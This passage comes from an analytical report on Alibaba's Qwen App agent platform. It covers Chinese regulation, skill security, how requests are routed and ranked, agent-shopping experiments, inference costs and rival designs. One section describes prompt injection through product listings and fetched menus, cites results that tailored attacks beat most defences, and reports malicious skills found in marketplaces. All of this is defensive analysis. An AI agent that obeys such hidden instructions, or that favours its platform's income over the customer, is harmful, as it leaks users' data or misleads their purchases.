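The measures explain less well why both companies closed everything, because they apply to continuing emotional interaction, and an agent that someone made to correct their English essays would hardly qualify. Cost is one plausible explanation, since a platform full of user-written characters would have to identify which ones acted as companions and keep checking as their creators changed them. If few people used the feature, ending it would have been cheaper, but neither company has confirmed this.

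Alibaba opened its platform for company agents 26 days later, so it had not given up on all outside agents. A courier company's agent is easier to supervise than a character written by an anonymous user, because it has a clear job and an identifiable business behind it.

### Brand agents and the rules on human-like AI

Five government departments issued the measures on 10 April 2026. Chen (2026), in *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services*, lists national security, the public interest and users' rights among the measures' aims. Fudan University's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026) adds the concern that users may become emotionally dependent on human-like AI services.

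The December 2025 draft definition, quoted in a commentary by 贾维恒 and 龙继伟 (2026), covered services that imitate human personality, thinking and communication and interact emotionally with people. In the final text, which the law firm City-Yuwa (2026) translated into Japanese, the emotional interaction has to be continuing. A customer-service agent that apologises for a late parcel might have met the draft definition but probably doesn't meet the final one.

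A name and a cheerful manner should not be enough to bring a brand's agent under the measures. Swan Daojia's Ebao, for example, can presumably be friendly while it books a cleaner without being covered. A coffee chain's agent would be more likely to be covered if it greeted a customer every morning, remembered that they had been lonely and comforted them between orders. The memory and unprompted messages that Alibaba promised in June would create a continuing interaction, but whether it became emotional would depend on how the brand wrote the agent's persona.

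It is also unclear who would be responsible. 董慧娟 and 汪彬 (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, argue that the measures should define their terms and whom they regulate more clearly. They propose different duties for direct and indirect providers. The coffee chain might then be responsible for the persona, and Alibaba for its checks before allowing the agent into the app.

*AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (段志超, 王雨婷 et al., 2026) describes two other sets of rules from 2026 that may apply. On 2 April, ten departments issued measures on the ethical review of AI. The other set, draft rules on digital virtual humans, could matter to a brand that gives its agent a face. Neither set is specifically about agents that place orders or make payments.

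### Hidden instructions and harmful skills

An agent reads text written by many people other than its user, such as menus, product reviews, flat listings and shared files. A language model can't reliably tell information from instructions in this text, so someone could hide an instruction in a product listing. This attack, known as prompt injection, might make the agent recommend the wrong product or send private information to a stranger.

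The damage a hidden instruction can do depends on the agent's permissions. If the agent can only read a menu, the instruction might lead it to recommend the wrong dish. If it can also open the user's files and send messages, the same instruction could expose a medical report. Having the user approve each payment is a useful last check on spending, but it doesn't protect information the agent has already sent out.

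In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve published defences against prompt injection and against attempts to make models break their rules. Most were originally reported to stop nearly all attacks. Attacks designed around each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Real attackers may have less skill or patience, but the result is a good reason not to rely on a filter alone.

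Skills bring a related risk, because a developer who installs one gives the agent someone else's instructions and sometimes their code. In *Agent Skills in the Wild*, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 42,447 skills from two marketplaces and analysed 31,132 with an automated scanner. It found at least one security weakness in 26.1% of the analysed skills, and serious patterns that strongly suggested harmful intent in 5.2%. Skills that included runnable scripts had about twice the odds of a weakness.

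Those marketplaces were not the Qwen App's, and an ordering skill from KFC comes from a company with a reputation to lose. The researchers also found that the scanner made mistakes. About 13% of the skills it flagged had no weakness, and it missed about 17% of the skills that had one.

Alibaba Cloud also scans skills that developers upload for their own agents. According to its reference page for uploaded skills, a new skill has the status `checking` until the scan finishes. It then becomes either `active`, which lets the developer attach it to an agent, or `rejected`, with a list of the problems in each file. The page doesn't give the scanner's error rate, and Alibaba has not said whether the Qwen App uses the same process.

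Agents stay on the version of a skill that passed the scan, so its author can't get a harmless version approved and then replace it with a harmful one in everyone's agents. But this protection covers only the uploaded files. If the skill fetches a menu from an outside server, the menu can change every minute, and any instruction hidden in it arrives after the scan.

Narrow permissions help in those cases. A courier's agent needs the address for one collection, not the whole address book, and an agent that compares products doesn't need access to the user's files. It also makes sense to enforce such limits in ordinary code rather than through the model, because a hidden instruction can't override a fixed rule.

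The version lock makes it harder to withdraw a skill. If its author deletes it from Alibaba Cloud, agents that already have it attached keep working as before. That is convenient when the author is only tidying up, but if the skill turns out to be harmful, each developer has to learn of the problem and remove the skill from their own agents.

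## How the app chooses which company answers

Routing is the assistant's choice of which skill, agent or company handles a request. Customers can choose the company themselves by asking for a meal from KFC, for example, or by typing @ and picking SF Express's agent. When a customer asks only for "a coffee nearby", Qwen makes the choice, which largely determines who makes the sale.

### Requests that name a brand

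A request that names a brand can still match more than one service. "Get me a Mixue lemonade" could go to Mixue's own pickup skill or to Alibaba's instant delivery, and Alibaba can earn money from both the sale and the courier's trip if the drink is delivered.

If the customer hasn't said whether they are willing to walk, a good assistant would ask or remember their answer from last time. Alibaba doesn't say in its announcements which of these Qwen does.

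### Requests that leave the choice open

When a user asks for "a coffee nearby", Qwen first needs a list of candidates. In early June, the only outside companies known to take pickup orders through skills were Luckin and KFC, which also sells coffee. An independent café next door might have appeared on Amap's map, but Qwen had no skill for ordering from it.

Qwen then has to rank the candidates, considering whether the shop sells what the customer likes, how far away it is, what the drink costs after coupons and where the customer has bought coffee before. The weight of each factor can change during the conversation. A customer who replies "something cheaper", for example, is in effect raising the weight on price. *Qwen-Taobao integration to boost 618 shopping* (Cheng, 2026) describes a trial of shopping in the app in which Qwen refined its recommendations as the user's preferences changed.

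Commercial terms are different because a fee that a shop pays the platform doesn't benefit the customer. The example below shows what happens when these terms affect which shop the app chooses. The shops, prices and scores are invented, and each score runs from 0 to 10.

| Offer | Price | Distance | Fit | Nearness | Cheapness | Past choices | Platform's income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corner café | 24 yuan | 100 m | 8 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
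| Discount chain | 12 yuan | 800 m | 6 | 3 | 10 | 4 | 10 |
| Usual shop | 18 yuan | 400 m | 8 | 7 | 6 | 10 | 2 |

Each offer's total is the sum of its scores, each multiplied by its weight. In the first three rows below, one factor counts for 60%, fit for 20% and the other two for 10% each. In the row on past choices, for example, the usual shop's total is 0.6 × 10 + 0.2 × 8 + 0.1 × 7 + 0.1 × 6 = 8.9.

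| Main weight | Corner café | Discount chain | Usual shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearness, 60% | **7.8** | 4.4 | 7.4 |
| Cheapness, 60% | 3.8 | **7.9** | 6.9 |
| Past choices, 60% | 2.8 | 4.9 | **8.9** |
| None: 25% for each of the four customer factors | 5.0 | 5.8 | **7.8** |
| Platform's income, 30%, and 17.5% for each customer factor | 4.7 | **7.0** | 6.0 |

The usual shop ranks first by a wide margin when the four customer factors have equal weight. The discount chain moves ahead of it once the platform's income gets more than 20% of the total weight. The customer would have trouble noticing, because a 12-yuan coffee is a sensible suggestion.

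Qwen may instead have a language model read the offers and pick one without calculating a total like this. The model would still favour some features over others, but those preferences would come from its training and instructions, so they couldn't be looked up in a table.

### What Alibaba discloses about ranking

路雨晴 (2026) wrote in *当AI劝你下单：入口热，需求冷？* on 17 September that neither Qwen nor its rival Doubao had published how it selects products and services. In June, Alibaba's product lead had listed "service matching" (服务匹配) among the abilities the app had developed with Alibaba's own agents, as 东方财富网 reported, but did not explain how it worked.

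路雨晴 gives a second-hand account, from the outlet Growthbox, of how Qwen ranks products. Qwen supposedly ranks them by how well they match the user's need, how reliable the seller is (judged by complaints and returns), and how good the deal is. The account doesn't cover distance or whether Alibaba's own services get extra weight.

ByteDance has been more specific about its assistant, Doubao. Hotels pay 12% of each order that comes through Doubao, and its head of public relations, Liu Xing, said hotels can't pay to influence recommendations or ranking. Even so, a percentage commission gives the platform a reason to prefer expensive rooms, since it earns 72 yuan on a 600-yuan room and 36 yuan on a 300-yuan one. Cui Lili of Shanghai University of Finance and Economics pointed out that outsiders have no technical way to check how the system works.

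In *測試 ChatGPT 廣告* (2026), OpenAI makes a similar promise that ads don't change ChatGPT's answers. Outsiders can't easily check that either, but users can at least hold the company to a specific promise. Neither Growthbox's account nor Alibaba's June statement includes such a promise for Qwen.

Some Chinese shoppers already complain that AI shopping assistants push whichever sellers spend most on advertising (黎文婕, 2026, *用AI购物，真香还是大可不必？*), though their complaints don't prove that this happens. The article also cites a Shanghai consumer council survey with 4,308 responses, in which 84.56% had tried choosing products with AI and only 16.06% thought it matched products accurately. 黎文婕 concludes that more than 80% of users find AI recommendations unreliable. This overstates the result, because many of those users may think the recommendations are sometimes right.

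### Alibaba's own services as competitors

Alibaba runs services that compete with the companies it has invited into the app. If a customer asks to send a document to Shanghai without naming a courier, Qwen could pass the request to SF's agent or to that of Cainiao, which Alibaba owns. If the customer wants fried chicken, Qwen could use KFC's pickup skill or Alibaba's instant delivery.

黎文婕 argues that e-commerce companies don't spend heavily on AI to send customers to competitors, so their assistants will show self-preference, favouring the platform's own services when its interests conflict with the user's. One shopper in 黎文婕's article asked several assistants what a beginner at the gym should buy. The general-purpose ones either drew their products from a single platform or gave prices and descriptions that didn't match the seller's page.

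The concern is older than AI assistants. Tongji University's business school (Tongji SEM) describes research by Wang Ruitong and Qiu Ye on platforms that recommend products while selling their own, and it names Alibaba as an example.

Alibaba could favour its own services without a rule that puts them first, for example by making delivery the default or by giving Qwen more detailed data about Cainiao than about SF. The research firm QuestMobile put Doubao's citation rate for content from Douyin, ByteDance's video app, at 97.7% on questions about travel destinations. That may be because Douyin has a lot of good travel videos, but an assistant that gets most of its information from its owner's other apps will still tend to recommend what those apps cover.

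The usual reply is that an assistant loses users if it recommends badly. People can switch to Doubao in seconds, and if they did, Alibaba would have wasted the money it spent over the Spring Festival persuading them to try Qwen. Alibaba also needs outside companies to keep connecting their services, which they have little reason to do if Qwen never sends them a customer.

This is a good argument when users check the AI's recommendations, because they would probably notice an overpriced hotel. In a travel survey cited by 路雨晴, 66.2% of users went back to a conventional travel site to verify an AI recommendation, and only 15.2% trusted the AI enough to buy directly.

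Few people would do the same for coffee. Zhuang Shuai, a retail consultant, says instant-retail shoppers typically decide in under ten seconds and have little interest in comparing prices. Alibaba therefore has the least reason to fear losing users over the small, frequent purchases that best suit an assistant. There is no evidence that Qwen favours Alibaba's services over its partners', but a slight preference for delivery over pickup could last for years without driving many users away.

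### Competition and algorithm rules

Several Chinese laws are relevant to routing, though lawmakers wrote them for search results and product pages. The E-Commerce Law requires platforms to label paid search results as advertisements and to distinguish their own sales from those of other sellers. Alibaba can put a label beside each paid result when Qwen lists ten coffee shops, but when Qwen recommends a single shop, the label has to be part of the answer, including when the customer hears it through AI glasses.

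Rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, require companies to publish the basic principles, purpose and main workings of their recommendations. Users can also refuse personalised recommendations, as they can refuse personalised marketing. If neither Qwen nor Doubao has published its selection logic, as 路雨晴 reports, the companies behind them may not be meeting the disclosure requirement. They could argue that a general description is enough, since the rules do not require them to reveal exact weights.

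The same rules forbid companies from using algorithms to restrict other internet services unreasonably. The ban could cover an assistant that excluded a courier's agent for no good reason, but a slightly lower ranking would be harder to challenge.

Under the Anti-Monopoly Law, self-preference is not illegal in itself. A regulator would first have to show that Alibaba dominates a relevant market, then that its conduct harmed competition without a good reason. A 2022 draft of the detailed rules on dominance included a clause on self-preference, but the regulator dropped it from the final version in 2023.

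In April 2021, China's market regulator found Alibaba dominant in the country's online retail platform services and fined it 18.2 billion yuan for pressing merchants not to sell on rival platforms. That finding doesn't automatically extend to AI assistants, where Qwen competes with Doubao and others. The regulator could still argue that Alibaba was using its position in one market to gain an advantage in the other.

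### Magentic Marketplace

Simulations offer some evidence of how AI agents choose when nobody tells them which company to use. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Bansal, Hua and colleagues, a team mostly from Microsoft, built a market of synthetic customers and businesses, each with its own agent. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. A customer might want a particular Mexican dish from a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. The customer's agent would search for restaurants, ask them questions, receive offers and pay for one.

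The researchers measured how much each customer gained from a purchase:

*gain = value × fit − price*

Fit is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. The value is set at twice the average price of the items. If coffee costs 20 yuan on average, the right coffee is worth 40 yuan, so a customer who pays 18 yuan gains 22 if the coffee is right and loses 18 if it is wrong.

When the agents received a shortlist of the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. But the agents tended to accept whichever offer arrived first. They chose it 60–100% of the time, depending on the model and the type of business, and rarely chose the third. The tendency was weakest when GPT-4.1 chose a building contractor, but even then it accepted the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3%.

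If Qwen asked several coffee chains' agents for offers and behaved like this, the chain whose server replied fastest would have a large advantage, even if another chain had better coffee. Alibaba could avoid this fairly easily by having the app's software collect all the offers before showing any to the model.

The agents also chose worse from longer lists. When the number of search results rose from three to 100, customers' total gain fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4, though the researchers ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. An app meant to be open to every company could have thousands of coffee shops connected. Other software would then have to make a shortlist before the model chose, and that shortlist would largely determine which company answered.

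The order of the search results had little effect on the stronger models. But the small Qwen3-4B chose the third of three identical restaurants 57.1% of the time, when an even choice would give 33.3%. It was also vulnerable to fake awards and hidden instructions in business descriptions, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of them. Qwen3-4B is much weaker than a flagship such as Qwen3.7-Max, so its results are a poor guide to how the Qwen App behaves.

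### What Is Your AI Agent Buying?

A second experiment, *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025), tested how labels, position and ratings affect an AI agent's choice. The researchers showed agents a mock shop page with eight products in two rows of four and asked them to buy one for a typical person. For each of eight product categories, including toothpaste, staplers and washing machines, they created 500 versions of the page with randomly assigned positions, prices, ratings, review counts and labels. This let them separate the effect of a label from the quality of the product that carried it.

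They then fitted a statistical model that gives each feature a coefficient, *β*. If an agent chooses a product with probability *p*, adding the feature changes the probability to:

*p′ = p·e^β / (1 − p + p·e^β)*

For Claude Sonnet 4, the coefficient for an "Overall Pick" label is 1.060, so the label raises the chance that the agent chooses a product from, for example, 10% to 24.3%. The table shows the same calculation for other changes. The position rows come from putting the published coefficients into the formula, and the combined row assumes that the two effects add.

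| Change to a product chosen 10% of the time | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Move from bottom row to top row | 27% | 24% | 14% |
| Both of the above | 25% | 20% | 11% |
| "Overall Pick" label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating 0.1 higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

All three agents penalized products with a "Sponsored" label. But an advertiser that pays for a place in the top row still benefits, because the advantage of the position outweighs the penalty. If Alibaba sent Qwen a list with paid results at the top and no labels, the model would have no basis for discounting them.

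The platform's own endorsement, an "Overall Pick" label, had a much larger effect. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, a seller with the label could charge 138% more and still be just as likely to be chosen. A platform that assigns such labels has a powerful way to favour particular sellers, including itself.

These effects persisted when Allouah and colleagues replaced the web page with a ranked list in plain text, which is closer to how Qwen would receive data from a skill. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference. The agents also made simpler mistakes. When one of several otherwise identical products was slightly cheaper, GPT-4.1 failed to choose it about 9% of the time.

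Sellers can take advantage of these habits. When the researchers had another AI rewrite one product's description, without inventing features, its share of purchases rose by an average of 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on the buying agent. Most rewrites had no clear effect, but one raised the share by 23.6 points. Chinese companies already pay for generative engine optimisation (GEO), a similar service that tailors content so that AI systems recommend it. According to ciw.news, the Chinese GEO market grew 215% year on year in the second quarter of 2025.

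### From a simulated market to the live app

Both experiments used models from 2025, so their exact percentages are unlikely to hold for newer models. Allouah and colleagues found that when Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preference switched from the bottom row to the top. An update to the Qwen model could similarly move sales from one coffee chain to another overnight, even if neither chain changed its prices and Alibaba didn't intend the shift.

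The experiments measure a model's tendencies, but routing in the app also depends on Alibaba's software, which controls what information the model receives and in what order. Real customers who get a bad recommendation may also complain or go elsewhere, whereas the simulated customers in *Magentic Marketplace* never learned from experience.

The simulations are most useful for deciding what to test. Researchers could ask Qwen for "a coffee nearby" several hundred times from new accounts in different parts of a city, then compare its suggestions with every shop it could have offered. If it kept proposing delivery when a cheaper pickup order was available two minutes away, Alibaba would need to explain why. The test would measure the result that matters to the customer and the shop, but it wouldn't reveal the cause.

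### Why merchants join or hold back

KFC, Luckin and Mixue already have their own mobile ordering, so they don't need Qwen to sell online. Yum China, which runs KFC in China, reported that digital orders made up about 90% of its sales in 2024. That figure includes orders from delivery platforms and in-store kiosks, so the share from KFC's own app and mini programs is lower. Luckin built its business around orders through its app and mini programs.

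When customers open Luckin's app, they see only Luckin's drinks. The company can suggest a larger cup or a new flavour, and it learns what they looked at but didn't buy. If they ask Qwen for coffee instead, Luckin may be one of several options, and through a skill it sees only the orders it receives. ITBear's commentary says merchants worry about becoming a mere channel, and argues that running their own agents reduces that worry. A branded agent gives a company more contact with its customers, but only after they have chosen it.

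Companies join mainly for the chance of new customers. In an invented example, a coffee chain makes 6 yuan on each order before the costs of selling through Qwen, which are 1 yuan per order.

| Of 100 orders through Qwen | Profit from new orders | Added cost on all orders | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 would not otherwise have gone to the chain | 180 yuan | 100 yuan | Gain of 80 yuan |
| 10 would not otherwise have gone to the chain | 60 yuan | 100 yuan | Loss of 40 yuan |

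The chain breaks even when about 17 of the 100 orders are new. A regular customer who switches from the chain's app to Qwen only adds a cost. But if the chain stays out and its competitors join, it may lose some of those regulars, so joining could make sense even when few orders are new.

Luckin has good reason to care whether Qwen answers a request for "a coffee nearby" with Luckin's pickup skill or Alibaba's delivery service. Luckin pays no courier fees when a customer orders through Qwen and picks up the coffee. Its delivery expenses roughly tripled year on year in the third quarter of 2025, when China's delivery platforms were competing with heavy subsidies.

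Mixue gets nearly all its revenue from selling ingredients and equipment to the franchisees who run its shops, so it benefits from almost any extra drink sold, whichever route the order takes. The franchisee has to make a profit on that drink after paying for ingredients and any platform fees, and may be less enthusiastic about an assistant that mostly moves existing customers to a channel that costs more to sell through.

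## What the platform costs and how rivals connect services

Alibaba pays for the computing power used by every message to Qwen, whether or not the customer buys anything. With older internet products, such as a coffee chain's ordering app, one more person browsing the menu cost the company almost nothing once the app was built. 沈 described the change as a problem for the whole industry, because a larger audience now brings a larger computing bill.

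### The inference cost of one lunch

Inference cost is the computing cost of running a model each time someone uses it. Models process text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of words, and developers usually pay per million tokens. They pay a higher rate for output, the text the model generates, than for input, the text it is given.

An agent reads far more than it writes. Each time the model chooses the next step, the software normally sends it the whole conversation again, including the skill's instructions and any menus it has already received. If an order takes *n* model calls, the first input has *A* tokens and each later input is *B* tokens longer than the one before, then:

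*total input = nA + B·n(n − 1)/2*

Suppose the KFC order takes ten model calls, with 6,000 input tokens in the first and 1,000 more in each later call. These figures are assumptions because Alibaba has not published its own. The model would then read 105,000 tokens in total and, at 300 tokens per call, write only 3,000. With 20 calls it would read 310,000 tokens, almost three times as many, so a customer who keeps changing their mind is expensive to serve.

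The German broadcaster DW (2026) reported on 3 August 2026 that DeepSeek's V4-Flash cost $0.14 per million input tokens and $0.28 per million output tokens. At those prices, the order above would cost about 1.6 US cents, or 0.11 yuan. Ten days later, DeepSeek raised its prices several-fold, according to *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times* (Rai, 2026). At five times the old prices, the order would cost about 0.53 yuan.

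Alibaba's own cost could be lower, because it runs its own models and so doesn't pay another developer's profit margin, and because software can often avoid reprocessing the unchanged part of an input. It could be higher if the model is larger. DW also published estimates by the testing firm Artificial Analysis of what various models cost per benchmark task. The table converts them at 6.8 yuan to the dollar.

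| Model | Average cost per benchmark task | In yuan | As a share of a 57-yuan meal |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Flash, before the price rise | $0.03 | 0.20 | 0.4% |
| Kimi K3 | $0.86 | 5.85 | 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $1.86 | 12.65 | 22% |
| Claude Fable 5 | $3.15 | 21.42 | 38% |

The benchmark tasks are much harder than ordering lunch, so these costs don't apply to a KFC order. They do show why a developer would reserve an app's largest model for jobs like planning a week's travel. Alibaba has not said which Qwen model handles food orders.

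### What a partner pays, and what Alibaba would need

Alibaba's announcements don't include a price list for partners. The reports on the June opening and the August platform launch mention no charge for connecting a skill or an agent and no commission on orders. They also don't specify who pays for the computing when Qwen talks to a customer on a partner's behalf. Connecting may well be free for now, since Alibaba needs partners more than their fees, but Alibaba doesn't promise this in its announcements. A company that runs its own agent also has to pay for its own model.

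The most useful comparison is the 12% of each order that hotels pay when a booking comes through ByteDance's Doubao. On a 57-yuan meal, 12% would be 6.84 yuan, many times the estimated cost of the conversation. But that money would also have to cover conversations that don't end in an order, such as when people ask what is nearby or compare two meals and then eat at the canteen.

If a conversation costs *c*, a share *q* of conversations end in an order, and the average order is worth *V*, Alibaba covers its inference cost with a commission of:

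*r = c / (q·V)*

The example below assumes that every conversation costs 0.50 yuan and that commission is Alibaba's only income. It leaves out the costs of staff, refunds and marketing. The order values are invented, apart from the 57-yuan meal, which comes from the KFC example.

| Conversations that end in an order | Inference cost per order | Commission needed on 8 yuan of lemonade | On a 57-yuan meal | On a 600-yuan hotel room |
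|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 yuan | 12.5% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| 20% | 2.50 yuan | 31% | 4.4% | 0.4% |
| 5% | 10.00 yuan | 125% | 17.5% | 1.7% |

At a 12% commission, the KFC meal breaks even if about 7% of conversations end in an order. The break-even rate is under 1% for the hotel room and 52% for the lemonade. Real conversations about hotels are probably longer and more expensive, but even at ten times the cost, the room would break even if 7% of them led to a booking.

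People are most likely to hand over cheap, frequent purchases to an assistant, which is awkward for Alibaba. Mixue's customers, for example, would start many conversations but bring in very little commission. Alibaba could reduce the cost of those conversations by using a small model for simple orders, or accept a loss on drinks in the hope that the same people later book a holiday.

The share of Qwen conversations that lead to a paid order is not public. Alibaba's management said in August that 250 million users had tried AI-driven shopping through the app's agent functions since its launch, according to *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* (饶, 2026). That figure counts people, including those who came for the free drinks of the Spring Festival promotion. 饶 noted that how often the assistant completes tasks, and how often those tasks lead to sales, still needed verification.

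Payment fees would not cover the gap. Alipay usually charges merchants roughly 0.6%, or 0.34 yuan on the meal, which is less than the assumed cost of a single conversation. The fee also goes to Alipay's owner, Ant Group, in which Alibaba has only a minority stake.

Advertising could bring in more money, but 沈 argues that when the assistant handles a task from beginning to end, conventional ads are hard to insert without spoiling the experience. If each conversation costs 0.50 yuan and one in ten carries an ad, each ad would have to earn 5 yuan to cover the cost. A hotel might pay that much for a likely guest, but a lemonade shop wouldn't.

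### What the subscriptions cover

In August, Alibaba introduced three paid tiers for the Qwen app's office assistant, according to TechNode's *Alibaba's Qwen app introduces paid office assistant plans* (2026). They cost 19, 49 and 128 yuan a month, or 200, 568 and 1,499 yuan a year. Subscribers get larger quotas for office work, and Alibaba sells separate credits for generating video. Basic access to the app remains free, and Alibaba does not charge users for using it to order food.

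At the assumed cost of 0.50 yuan per conversation, a 19-yuan subscription would cover 38 ordering conversations. A subscription could therefore in principle support an errand assistant, particularly one that handles harder tasks than buying coffee. But someone who can use KFC's own app without a fee is unlikely to pay a monthly one to order by talking.

ByteDance also announced paid plans for Doubao in early May, reportedly starting at 68 yuan, with a professional version to follow in late June. Doubao lost about 6.07 million monthly users in May, a fall of 1.81% and its first since it began growing on a large scale. 沈 cites analysts who blame the announcement. That would be a weak explanation by itself, since nobody had to pay yet and such a small drop in one month could have several causes.

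### Alibaba's November results

Alibaba's results of 19 November 2026 give an idea of the total cost. 饶 reported that the group's AI labs and applications segment had revenue of 4.435 billion yuan in the quarter to September, up 51% from a year earlier. Its adjusted loss before interest, tax and amortisation was 10.503 billion yuan, up from 3.435 billion a year earlier but down from about 13.9 billion in the previous quarter.

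Alibaba attributed the higher revenue to demand for agent products. It said its loss was larger than a year before because it invested more in AI capabilities and spent more on inference for the Qwen App.

Adding the loss to the revenue gives costs of about 14.9 billion yuan, or 3.37 yuan for every yuan of revenue. The same calculation gives about 6.4 billion yuan for the previous year, so costs rose to about 2.3 times their earlier level while revenue grew by half.

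The loss covers more than the agent platform. Alibaba created the segment in the June quarter by combining its AI model labs, the Qwen consumer business and QwenWork, its office product. Training a new model could cost billions of yuan regardless of how many orders customers place through the app, and the published figures don't separate that spending from the app's.

The segment's figures allow a rough check on the break-even example. In June Alibaba counted over 100 million service conversations a day. At that rate, the 92-day September quarter would have had about 9.2 billion. At 0.50 yuan each, they would have cost 4.6 billion yuan, or 31% of the segment's costs, which is high but possible. An average much above 1.60 yuan would be impossible, because the conversations alone would have cost more than the whole segment. Many were simple requests for directions, so the true average is probably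 well below 0.50 yuan.

Some of the spending also stays within the group. Alibaba listed the AI labs' demand for training and inference among the sources of growth in its cloud business, which made an adjusted profit of 8.838 billion yuan in the same quarter. When the labs pay the cloud business, their segment's loss and the cloud segment's revenue both increase, but Alibaba still pays for the chips and electricity used.

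Subscriptions would have to grow a great deal to cover the segment's loss of 3.5 billion yuan a month. At August's prices, that loss equals the monthly fees of about 27 million people on the top tier, or 184 million on the cheapest, before the cost of serving them. The whole app had 166 million monthly users in March.

Alibaba can afford the loss for some time, because its e-commerce business made an adjusted profit of 38.9 billion yuan in the quarter. But the group's free cash flow was negative 34.5 billion yuan after heavy spending on data centres, and its chief executive, Eddie Wu, expects cash flow to turn positive only in the second half of 2028. Partners that connect for free today may have to pay a commission before then.

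### Four ways to reach the same restaurant

Alibaba's rivals face similar computing costs, but not all of them need KFC to build something new. An assistant can use an interface KFC supplies, open KFC's mini program, pass the request to another company's agent, or tap through an ordinary app on the phone's screen. The figures for Tencent and the Doubao app come from 沈's article of 5 June 2026.

| Route | Example | Whose consent it needs | Last reported status | Users |
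|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner interface | Qwen App | The partner, Alibaba and the customer | Live since June 2026 | 166 million a month, March 2026 |
| Mini program | WeChat agent | Tencent and the customer, and possibly each mini program's owner | Prototype in testing, June 2026 | 1.4 billion for WeChat as a whole, June 2026 |
| Agent to agent | Yuanbao and Xiaomei | Tencent, Meituan and the customer | Partnership agreed, June 2026 | Just over 40 million a month for Yuanbao's own app, early 2026 |
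| Screen operation | Doubao phone | The customer and the phone maker, though app owners can block it | Technical preview, December 2025 | Reportedly about 30,000 phones in the first batch |

The numbers in the last column measure different things. WeChat's 1.4 billion people use a messaging app, and almost none of them had access to the agent in June, though Tencent could reach them quickly. Qwen's 166 million had at least opened an AI assistant.

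### Mini programs and the WeChat agent

Luckin's mini program inside WeChat already contains its menu, its store list and a way to pay. In the prototype Tencent was testing in early June, a user swipes right in WeChat to reach the agent and asks for a taxi or a takeaway. The agent then uses the relevant mini programs, so the user doesn't have to open them.

沈 doesn't explain how the agent operates a mini program. The mini program's owner might label functions for it, such as "find a store" and "place an order", much like a Qwen skill. Or Tencent's software might read the pages and press the buttons itself. The second method would cover more companies sooner, but the agent could make mistakes if a company redesigned its menu page.

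The difference also affects consent. A company that labels its functions has clearly agreed to take part. If the agent instead operates the existing pages, Tencent might rely on the terms companies accepted when they published their mini programs, and the assistant could order from a coffee chain that never specifically agreed to this.

Tencent's great advantage is that shops are already on WeChat, which has on the order of a million mini programs, while reports of Qwen's August launch name twelve outside services. According to the reports 沈 cites, Tencent gave its agent project the highest internal priority and could have sought regulatory approval as early as June. Those reports describe a plan for a prototype, so they aren't evidence that the agent could reliably order food.

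### Yuanbao and Meituan's Xiaomei

Tencent is taking a different approach with Yuanbao, a separate assistant. It agreed with Meituan to connect Yuanbao to Xiaomei, Meituan's AI assistant. A user who wants dinner would ask Yuanbao, which would pass the job to Xiaomei, and Xiaomei would find a restaurant and complete the order through Meituan.

The restaurant doesn't need to do anything, because it already sells through Meituan. One agreement between two technology companies can therefore bring in a very large number of shops. Meituan still handles the work it knows best, including delivery, and Tencent doesn't have to learn how each restaurant deals with a missing drink.

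Tencent and Meituan have not published the technical design of their link, but Alipay's April 2026 slides for W3C show how a similar one can work. A service's agent first registers with the hub that connects the assistants. The assistant can then discover the agent, and the two authenticate each other before exchanging messages. The agent then returns data and the identifier of a card to display.

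Alipay has connected its agents to the system assistants on OPPO and Honor phones in this way, for tasks such as public transport and paying bills. It reports reaching more than 100 million devices, which is the number of phones where the service is available. The slides don't give the number of people who have used it. They also report a tenfold improvement in efficiency without describing how Alipay measured it.

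Two agents cost more to run than one because Yuanbao's model and Xiaomei's both have to process the request, so both companies pay for inference on the same order. The companies also have to split whatever the restaurant pays. This could work for a 100-yuan family meal but not for a cup of tea, for the same reason as in the break-even example.

### The Doubao phone

ByteDance's phone assistant can work without the restaurant's agreement. The company released it as a technical preview in December 2025 on the Nubia M153, a phone made by ZTE. The assistant looks at an image of the screen, works out which button to press and sends a simulated tap through a permission built into the phone's system. It repeats this with each new screen until the task is finished.

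In principle this works with any app a person can use, including those of companies that would never supply an interface to a competitor. But it is a slow and expensive way to place an order. If an order took 20 screens and each added 1,500 tokens to the input, the formula above would give 405,000 input tokens, nearly four times as many as in the KFC example. Developers can reduce this by discarding old screenshots, but the agent still has to get past pop-ups and promotions designed for human customers.

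App owners' consent still mattered in practice. Within days of the launch, users reported that WeChat was logging them out or blocking them from signing in, and ByteDance switched off the assistant's ability to operate WeChat. It then restricted the assistant's use in financial apps and some games. An app's owner can often detect automated taps and may have a good reason to stop them, since criminals use the same technique to empty accounts. The owner may also want to keep a rival out, and users who are locked out can't easily tell which reason applies.

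The phone is separate from the Doubao app, which had about 330 million monthly users in June, the most of any AI app in China. Screen operation would be a serious competitor to Qwen's partner network if ByteDance could offer it to all of those users, but an ordinary app doesn't have the system permission that the preview relied on. ByteDance would need more phone makers to grant that permission.

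### Apps in ChatGPT

The closest equivalent to Qwen's platform outside China is apps in ChatGPT, which OpenAI introduced in October 2025. The first partners included Booking.com, Expedia, Spotify and the property site Zillow. A user can name an app in a message, or ChatGPT can suggest one that fits the conversation.

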